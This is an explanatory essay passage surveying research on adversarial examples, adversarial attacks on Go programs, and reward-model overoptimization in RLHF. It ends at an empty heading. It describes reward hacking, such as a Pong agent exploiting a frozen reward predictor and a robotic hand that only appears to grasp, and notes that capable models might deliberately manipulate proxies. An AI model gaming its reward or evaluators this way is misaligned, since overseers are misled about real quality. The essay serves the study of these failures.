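In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered real photos and found that changes too small for people to see could make a network give almost any answer they chose. They called the altered photos adversarial examples. The correct label for such a photo is clear, because it looks the same to a person as the original.

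In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. They thought the results suggested that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. They also pointed out that much simpler classifiers, which only add up weighted pixels, have the same weakness.

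Szegedy and colleagues found that an image made to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers or trained on different photos. Yudkowsky's count of possible concepts gives no reason to expect this. The shared errors suggest that the networks have similar inductive biases, which differ from people's.

These searches stay very close to a real photo. A machine that builds whatever scores highest has no such limit, so the smiling-faces argument also requires evidence from unrestricted searches.

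### Searching without a starting photo

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, let the search produce any image. They tested a network trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a well-known network trained on 1.3 million photos to sort images into 1,000 classes. Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't use the gradient. It keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, randomly changes one of them, and replaces the stored image for any class in which the new image scores higher. This resembles repeating best-of-n selection many times, with each round drawing candidates from near the previous winners.

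Within 50 generations, changing single pixels produced static that the digit network classified as digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across classes was about 22 percent, although the search had reached 99 percent for 45 of them. A second version of the algorithm built images from formulas that tend to produce regular patterns, such as stripes and symmetrical shapes. AlexNet's median confidence in these images reached 88 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photos. Gradient ascent from a nearly blank image produced a third kind of picture, mostly unrecognizable but classified with 99.99 percent confidence.

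Many of the patterns contained fragments of the target object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. The score rewarded features that distinguished a class from the other 999 and didn't require the rest of the object. Some images repeated a fragment many times, and deleting the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. A molecular smiley face would be a similar fragment, because it has the curve of a smile without a person.

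One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of selecting images by the learned concept instead of the intended one. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved images from the same kind of formulas by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. They produced pictures that people could recognize, and a network trained on the same photos as AlexNet often gave the pictures labels related to the breeders' names for them. The formulas could therefore produce recognizable objects. Nguyen and colleagues had also hoped for recognizable objects, but when they selected images by the network's score, most of the results were meaningless to people.

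Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images on one network and showed them to a second that differed only in its random starting weights. With the photo networks, the second gave the same label as the first to about 64 percent of the images, but both were at least 99 percent confident about only 6 percent. Some errors come from the training data and the type of network, while others are specific to one network. The dependence test detects the network-specific errors more easily, because a search on a new network could find the others again.

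Nguyen and colleagues then tried to repair the networks by adding fooling images to the training set as a separate class. The digit network didn't improve. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of its training set, and the search still found new ones. With AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88 to 12 percent. But the retrained network had partly learned to detect the style of images made from formulas. It put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the new class, although people could recognize what the images showed. Nguyen and colleagues tested the repair only against images made from formulas, so its success is weak evidence that it would work against other kinds of search.

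"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" suggests that fooling images exist because a classifier divides up the space of all possible images, including vast regions with no training photos. The region it labels "starfish" can be far larger than the part containing real starfish photos. If so, a fooling image combines distribution shift with optimization pressure, since the search leads far from the training data. To separate the two, an experiment has to find errors among inputs that are as close to the training data as any others.

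### Errors without a change of distribution

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed a task for which they knew the intended concept exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. The network has to classify each point by which sphere it is on. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so all points on the same sphere are equally likely.

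A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Its error rate on either sphere is therefore very probably below 1 in 3 million, by the same calculation used for the hundred photos. Gilmer and colleagues then started from random points and followed the gradient toward a wrong answer, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step. They found errors this way, and on the inner sphere the nearest error was on average 0.18 away from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

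Every error the search found was on an input that could have appeared in training with the same correct label. Only the way inputs were selected had changed, so optimization pressure can cause a failure without any prior distribution shift.

The experiment also shows how much stronger gradient search can be than best-of-n selection. Twenty million random draws contained no errors, so picking the highest-scoring draw would have found none. Gradient ascent found errors in at most 1,000 steps. The limit of n × P(D) on best-of-n's error rate doesn't apply to gradient ascent, because it uses the slope of the score to choose each step instead of drawing at random.

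Geometry helps explain how such rare errors can be so close to most other inputs. On a three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a cap around the north pole that covers 1 percent of the surface begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator. On a 500-dimensional sphere of the same radius, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, and the 1 percent cap begins at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is therefore only about 0.10 from the cap.

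Gilmer and colleagues applied a theorem implying that no other arrangement of the errors would put them farther, on average, from a typical point. Any classifier that gets 1 percent of the sphere wrong will therefore have errors about this close to a typical point. To double the distance, training would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Networks of three designs came close to the limit set by the theorem.

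The errors of a simpler network can be analyzed exactly. In effect, this network squares each of a point's 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient, and puts the point on the outer sphere if the total is more than 1. It classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, but more than half of its coefficients were outside that range. For a random point, the coefficients that are too high and too low balance out. But if a point on the inner sphere lies along an axis with a coefficient of 1.2, the total is 1.2, and the network puts the point on the outer sphere.

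In another run, they started this network with every coefficient in the correct range, which made it perfectly accurate. Further training reduced its average loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, but pushed many coefficients out of range. After 1,000 training steps, they could again find errors by searching.

But such errors aren't inevitable. When the simpler network was trained on 50 million points instead of one million, all its coefficients were correct and it made no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method can produce a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. According to *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018), an ideal model that treats all rotations of a point alike would also make no errors on the spheres. In each case, the learner's inductive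 bias suits the problem.

Other researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews several of these results, which depend on assumptions about the data. Under some assumptions, even a perfect classifier is vulnerable, but adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region. The review lists the spheres as a case where even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples, but the simpler network's perfect result contradicts this.

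The theorem doesn't explain how close errors are for real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 percent of the images and was at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry alone doesn't force a digit network's errors to be that close, so training could move them farther away.

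### Everything a network calls "cat"

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) try to measure the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all images it labels "cat" with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they start with an image of random noise, follow the gradient toward "cat", reset any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop when the confidence passes 90 percent. They repeat this from fresh noise to collect up to a million samples.

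They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes of the samples, the ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². Samples that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of k. The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbors, because these two distances become more similar as the dimension rises. This method underestimates the dimension unless there are enormously many samples, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

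Their first test used a standard network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes. The network labeled 94.78 percent of the test images correctly. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio was about 3,060 for the network's classes and about 10 for real photos of a class. The neighbor method gave at least 500 for the network's classes and about 20 for the photos. Another standard network was tested on larger images of 150,528 numbers, and the participation ratio was above 130,000 for the network and about 20 for real photos.

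Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension had only two settings, 20 dimensions would allow about a million images, while the number of images allowed by 3,060 dimensions would have 922 digits.

The samples begin as noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions, and a short search leaves most of that variation in place. The participation ratio of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that the search can turn noise into an image the network labels "cat" without changing it much. It does not measure the share of all images that the network would label "cat". The comparison with photos is also uneven, because people would recognize many images that no camera produced, such as a cat photo with faint static over it. But the network labels the sampled noise "cat" with high confidence, although nobody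 would call it a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues next tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase. A real cat photo typically scores about 0.3 for a phrase like "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. They searched for images that score at least 0.6. For "a photo of a cat", the participation ratio of these images was 2,650 out of 3,072. For full-size images, the ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528 for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters. All the examples they show look like noise.

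The CLIP result is closest to the smiling-faces argument, because the images found by the search score about twice as high as typical real photos. A machine that made whatever CLIP rated as the best match for "cat" would produce one of these noise images. One such error was enough in the example of ten million designs, and CLIP has an enormous number of them.

The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for resistance to adversarial examples. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still labels correctly when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The standard network's robust accuracy was zero. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its classes tended to be, and the farther the search had to move random noise to reach them.

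Even in the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250, compared with about 10 for real photos, and samples from most classes still looked like noise. The directions in which the samples varied most matched those of real photos only slightly better than chance. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07 percent, however, the search turned noise into recognizable horses, dogs and deer. These classes had some of the lowest participation ratios, at 140, 133 and 80.

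Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks can't become fully robust until these dimensions fall to roughly those of human concepts. The correlation fits this hypothesis, but the training that makes networks robust could also lower the dimension as a side effect. The 90 percent threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks usually give correctly labeled test images only 60 to 70 percent confidence, while standard networks often exceed 95 percent, so the threshold is stricter for robust networks.

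### The dispute over squiggles

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed about whether training could remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, meaning special inputs that look typical but get the wrong label. He doubted that, by the time people were trying to build human-level AI by machine learning, anyone would have a competitive method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence". He also thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

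Christiano guessed that labeling every slight variation of a photo correctly takes a larger network and more data than labeling most photos correctly. He thought that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably make a network resistant to such variations. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Both predictions could come true, because Yudkowsky's has a deadline and assumes a very capable searcher, while Christiano's is about small changes to natural images and has no deadline.

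Adversarial training adds a search to ordinary training. In the version Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed, the search looks for the change to each training image, within a size limit, that most increases the network's loss. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. When Madry and colleagues attacked a digit-recognition network trained this way, they needed much larger changes to fool it, and many of these made sense to people, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that some meaningless pixel changes remained, and that Madry and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of attack could still work.

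In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues investigated why the errors exist. The essay illustrates their experiment with birds and bicycles. Bird photos altered so that a network calls them bicycles are labeled "bicycle", and bicycle photos altered so that it calls them birds are labeled "bird". Every label is wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images does well on unaltered photos. The faint patterns that the search added must therefore be real evidence about birds and bicycles, which networks use and people don't notice.

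This makes the squiggles look less like defects of gradient descent. A network that uses such a pattern has learned something true about the photos, as a weather detector would have in the tank story. The result supports Yudkowsky's premise that several concepts fit the same labels. It also gives some hope for Christiano's remedy, because adversarial training trains the learner not to rely on patterns that a small change can reverse. Salvatore and colleagues doubt that such patterns fully explain the result, because robust networks shrink the entire region assigned to a class rather than only ignoring particular features.

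Guy Gaziv and colleagues tested whether adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception. They trained networks to resist changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then searched for changes of up to size 30 that would alter the networks' answers. Two ordinary photos from the same collection typically differ by about 130. When people saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds, many of the images changed their answers in the same way, even though the search had used only the network's score. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people.

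The essay takes this as a sign that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible. The result is good evidence that adversarial training made the networks' judgments more like human ones. But it also shows that people make errors that a search can find, at least when they see an image only briefly. If people's answers can be manipulated, training a network on more of them won't always bring it closer to what people would say after careful thought.

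Robustness scores so far fit Yudkowsky's expectation that the problem would last. More than ten years after Szegedy and colleagues described it, one of the best networks in the comparison still classifies only 71.07 percent of images correctly under attack. The images are small and fall into only ten classes, and the attack can change each pixel value by at most about 3 percent of its range. The score is an upper limit, since a better attack might find more errors.

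In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report that later attacks bypassed more than 50 defenses published at leading conferences. Many failed against standard attacks that already existed when the defenses were published. Christiano's prediction is still unresolved, because robust accuracy has risen from zero to about 71 percent and nobody has shown how much data and capacity would be enough.

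Even if Christiano is right, the smiley faces could remain a problem. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that adversarial training requires a list of permitted changes and a correct label for every result. Researchers usually assume that any image close enough to a labeled photo has the same label. A machine that optimizes the world can produce cases far from any labeled photo, as the searches for fooling images did, and someone would have to label those cases. Asking people about each one would be slow, and a strong search might find cases that people would mislabel.

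### Superhuman programs that lose to a search

Larger networks provide some support for Hibbard's claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would classify as people do. When an object's shape and texture suggest different labels, people go by shape about 96 percent of the time. A commenter on the essay cited a network with 22 billion weights that did so a record 87 percent of the time. Commenters disagreed about how much of this came from scale and how much from deliberate changes to data and training, and one noted that the larger networks still had adversarial examples.

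Hibbard could dismiss photo classifiers as unintelligent, as he did the tank network, but it is harder to dismiss programs that play the board game Go, which far surpass the best human players. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, described attacks on one of them, KataGo, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its researchers and their collaborators trained an adversary to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The same strategy worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, and a DeepMind team found ways to beat its own copy of another, AlphaZero.

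The researchers chose Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit. The whole purpose of a Go program is to resist an opponent, which is only an extra requirement for an image classifier. KataGo also examines possible continuations before it moves, and a program that could do this without limit would play perfectly. More lookahead made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack could still succeed when KataGo used up to 10 million steps of lookahead per move, far more than it needs to outplay people.

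*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defenses against this weakness: training on hand-built examples of the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them. Nguyen and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with their digit network ten years earlier.

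These results are strong evidence against the idea that high ability removes the errors a search can exploit. They are weaker evidence about Hibbard's own claim, because a Go program's evaluation of a position doesn't come from human labels. The program learns from the results of games it plays against itself, and the rules determine who won. The intended concept, which player would win with perfect play, is therefore completely defined and doesn't involve human values. A search still found positions that KataGo evaluated wrongly, so making it perfectly clear what people want wouldn't be enough to prevent such errors.

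Hibbard could reply that a Go program is capable at only one thing, and that a machine with broader understanding would notice someone exploiting it. FAR.AI's researchers allowed for something similar in 2023, noting that KataGo poorly evaluates positions that require careful counting and that general systems at the human level might be naturally robust. They gave subjective probabilities of 20 percent that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society and 35 percent that nobody ever would.

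## Tests on learned reward models under optimization

Engineers train a reward model on human judgments of what is good, then use its score to train another system or select its outputs. The purpose is almost exactly to produce whatever the reward model rates highest, which is not why people build image classifiers. This arrangement, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now a very common way to train language models. It is also the closest laboratory counterpart to Hibbard's 2001 plan, which Yudkowsky criticized and which had the same two stages, with human happiness as the thing to recognize.

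The main difference is what the second system can do. In these experiments, it writes text, plays a game or moves a simulated robot. It can't make new kinds of objects, and engineers can stop it at any time.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without letting them see the score. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed better behavior. A network called the reward predictor learned to give clips scores that fit those choices. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e^r₁/(e^r₁ + e^r₂), so a clip with a two-point lead has about an 88 percent chance of being preferred. While the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward, people compared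 new clips of its behavior and the predictor learned from their answers.

People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. This result favors Hibbard, because a modest number of judgments conveyed the concept of a backflip well enough for an optimizer to produce actual backflips.

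The results were worse when Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start and then froze the predictor. In the tennis-like game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The comparisons in this test came from the game's own score, so human error can't explain the result. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward from early clips of an agent that could barely play. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

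The Pong failure combines a self-induced shift with optimization pressure. Any agent that improves will stop playing as it did early in training, whatever the predictor has learned. Optimization pressure led this agent to settle on endless volleys, because the frozen predictor rewarded them. A predictor that had learned the value of scoring would have led it to play differently.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games using human demonstrations and preference comparisons. The agents outplayed people in two of the games without seeing the score, but the researchers also reported cases of reward hacking.

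### Summaries that people stopped preferring

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the first careful measurement of optimization against a learned reward model with people judging language. They hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. They then trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model.

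Moderate optimization against a learned reward model worked well. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model about ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

To find the limit, Stiennon and colleagues optimized against an earlier version of the reward model with progressively weaker penalties. The summaries first improved and then got worse, falling further behind the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

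They published samples from a model with a divergence of 250. Best-of-n selection would need about 10^109 candidates to reach that divergence. The summaries were long, poor and full of oddities, but they still gave the rough gist of the post. This failure is much milder than the one Yudkowsky imagined, because a molecular smiley face has the shape of a smile but nothing else that people value.

Some of the errors appeared in ordinary tests, before any optimization. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger of two reward models scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. The smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score if it ended with "What should I do?", even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but made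 another more often, scoring a post's title printed twice above the title alone 42 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the smaller model.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring such a curve with real people is expensive, because someone has to judge new outputs at every strength of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion weights and had been trained on human comparisons. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one.

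The researchers then trained smaller networks, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict the gold model's choices. They used each of these proxies to score answers during best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, then scored the resulting answers with the gold model. Because the gold score defines the intended concept in this setup, they could check the true quality of as many answers as they liked.

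They plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, on a scale where the original model's answers average zero. Two formulas fit the curves well:

- for best-of-n selection, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α represents the gain from optimizing and β represents the loss that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β with a score of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a score of β times that distance, and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. (The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.)

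Gao and colleagues published α and β only as graphs, so this example uses invented best-of-n values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Selecting from ten candidates gives most of the benefit. As the number of candidates grows beyond 1,400, the selected answers get worse, but only slowly, and the answer selected from a million is still better than the one selected from ten.

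Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, the true score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20. It falls to 1.35 at a divergence of 64 and reaches zero at about 148, beyond which the answers are worse than they were before training.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the formula describes averages over many questions, and single questions are much less regular. For example, when the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers by the proxy's score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge and the gold model scored far lower. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly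 above the sponge.

The same rise and fall has appeared in other setups. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a different family of models, using a proxy with 1.3 billion weights and a gold model with 6.7 billion. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It occurs even in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

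### Two failures in one curve

Gao and colleagues use the four variants of Goodhart's law to interpret the curves. Regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed noise can explain why answers improve less than their proxy scores do, but not why they get worse. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which answers move outside the range where the proxy is accurate.

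In best-of-n selection, the candidates come from the same source as the answers in the proxy's training data, so optimization pressure alone exposes the proxy's errors, as in the experiment with the spheres. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes and can start to write answers it would almost never have written before. This is a self-induced shift, and its direction depends on the proxy's score.

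Comparing the methods also supports the earlier point that KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same true score. When Gao and colleagues instead plotted the true score against the proxy's score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score.

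### Larger proxies and more labels

Making the proxy larger delayed the decline and raised the peak. For reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as size increased. In the best-of-n example, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.16 raises the peak from 1.25 to 1.56 and moves it from 1,400 candidates to about 47,000. Hibbard expected better recognizers to make his design safer, and they did within the range Gao and colleagues tested, although every curve still has a peak.

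Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more comparisons gave higher true scores and less overoptimization, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with equal error on held-back comparisons perform equally well under best-of-1,000 selection, whether they reached that error through larger size or more data. If so, error on held-back comparisons is informative about performance under selection, at least for ranking similar reward models. Researchers don't rely on this, however. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations already measured a reward model's accuracy on fixed examples separately from the performance of the system trained with it.

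Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove two limits on the average gain:

- A policy whose KL divergence from the original is K can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows every true score.
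- N comparisons involve at most 2N answers, and the data reveal nothing about the others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2N, and its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2N)).

The second limit applies when all the answers suit the same prompt. If only a share p of them suit a given prompt, 2pN replaces 2N. The largest dataset in the experiments had 300,000 comparisons covering 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If answers to one prompt give no information about other prompts, the limit is σ√(2 log 601), or about 3.6σ. Doubling this limit would take about 130 billion answers per prompt.

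The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. A formula based on the smaller of log N and K explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because faster growth risks overoptimization. Their limits explain why the gains stop, but not why the true score then falls.

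Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable optimizer exploits a proxy faster, using language models of 1.2 and 6 billion weights. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was about the same. This is weak evidence against the idea that capability makes the problem worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the result rests on only two model sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

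People sometimes prefer an output that only looks good. The gold model can't represent this further source of error, because it is right by definition. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. They also caution that the proxies and the gold model are similar networks, so their errors may be more alike than a network's and a person's would be.

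### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Engineers usually include a KL penalty in RLHF to keep a model's outputs close to the kind its reward model has learned to judge. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, because the true score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

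Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether such a penalty can work at all depends on how common very large errors are in the proxy score. They define the error as the proxy score minus the true score. An error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential function of t, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential.

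Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Under the original model, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. If training raises that probability to 1 percent, the average proxy score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Larger errors can produce the same gain with even less divergence. Raising the probability of an error above 1 million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the average, but the divergence is just 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a gain of 15 from error would require a divergence of at least 112.

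When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous proxy score while behaving almost identically to the original model, because it occasionally gives an answer that the proxy vastly overrates. The average true score hardly changes, so almost all the apparent improvement is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and they think it more likely that the policy would diverge further from the original model as its reward grew.

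If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true score, and true scores have no upper limit, then weakening the penalty provably raises the expected true score without limit. Some of the optimization still increases the error instead of the true score.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores of tens of thousands of random or model-written texts looked roughly normal, although one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings. A policy that used the best string they found 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, though a stronger search might find larger errors.

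Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent, so that whatever makes a proxy overrate an answer also tends to make the answer bad.

They show with an example that even an unbiased proxy isn't safe. Suppose true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about unusually good and unusually bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores nearly all go to middling answers with large positive errors, because errors that large are far more common than answers that good. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a similar dependence between error and true quality, since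 the things that are easiest to produce and score as smiles are also the ones that don't involve a person.

Designers could rule out heavy tails by capping the score. But if true values have heavy tails, as a stock-trading program's profits do, a cap removes the incentive to seek the largest gains and avoid the largest losses.

### Several reward models at once

Another defense is to train an ensemble of reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. This protects only against errors that the models don't share. Suppose each of three models has a 1 percent chance of overrating a given bad answer. The chance that all three overrate it is one in a million if their errors are independent, but still 1 percent if their errors are identical.

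Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward predictors in 2017. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested more cautious rules in Gao and colleagues' setup, such as using the lowest score from any ensemble member. With these rules, best-of-n selection showed no overoptimization for up to 12,500 candidates. Plain averaging did overoptimize when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning put more optimization pressure on the ensemble, and the cautious rules prevented overoptimization entirely only when combined with a small KL penalty.

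Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that training a language model to score higher on one reward model could fail to raise its score on another trained on the same data. This comparison is close to the dependence test, and it shows that much of the optimization exploited peculiarities of one network.

Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members differed from the first stage of training, on general text, than when they differed only in the final stage, on human preferences. But Eisenstein and colleagues found some reward hacking that no ensemble prevented, because every member made similar errors. Averaging can't remove an inductive bias that all the networks share. Szegedy and colleagues had similarly found that images made to fool one classifier could also fool another.

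Later work has mostly tried to get the benefits of an ensemble with less compute or to make its members more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* trained one network with three outputs instead of three separate networks. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other approaches, including averaging the weights of several reward models and using networks that send different inputs to different specialized parts.

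### Fresh labels

In RLHF, Hibbard's 2004 remedy of continuous relearning takes the form of collecting new comparisons during training. People judge the system's current outputs, the reward model learns from those judgments, and optimization resumes. In Pong, this kept Christiano and colleagues' agents from getting stuck in endless volleys.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of relabeling, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a run of distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, raises the final true score by βd log k. With the values used earlier for reinforcement learning, one run of distance 8 scores 1.35, while two runs of distance 4 score 1.78 each, or 3.56 in total. The formula can't hold for very large k, since it would imply unlimited improvement from relabeling alone.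 New labels also don't reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in a simulation with a gold model. Overoptimization decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimization.

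These results support Hibbard's view that relearning can correct errors that a search has exposed. Two conditions in the experiments help relearning succeed. The judgments come from people or a gold model outside the system, so the system can't replace its judges with something whose approval is easier to get, and nothing irreversible happens between rounds. Yudkowsky objected that neither condition would hold for a sufficiently powerful machine, and experiments with summaries or Atari games can't test that.

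### Learned judgments and coded scorers

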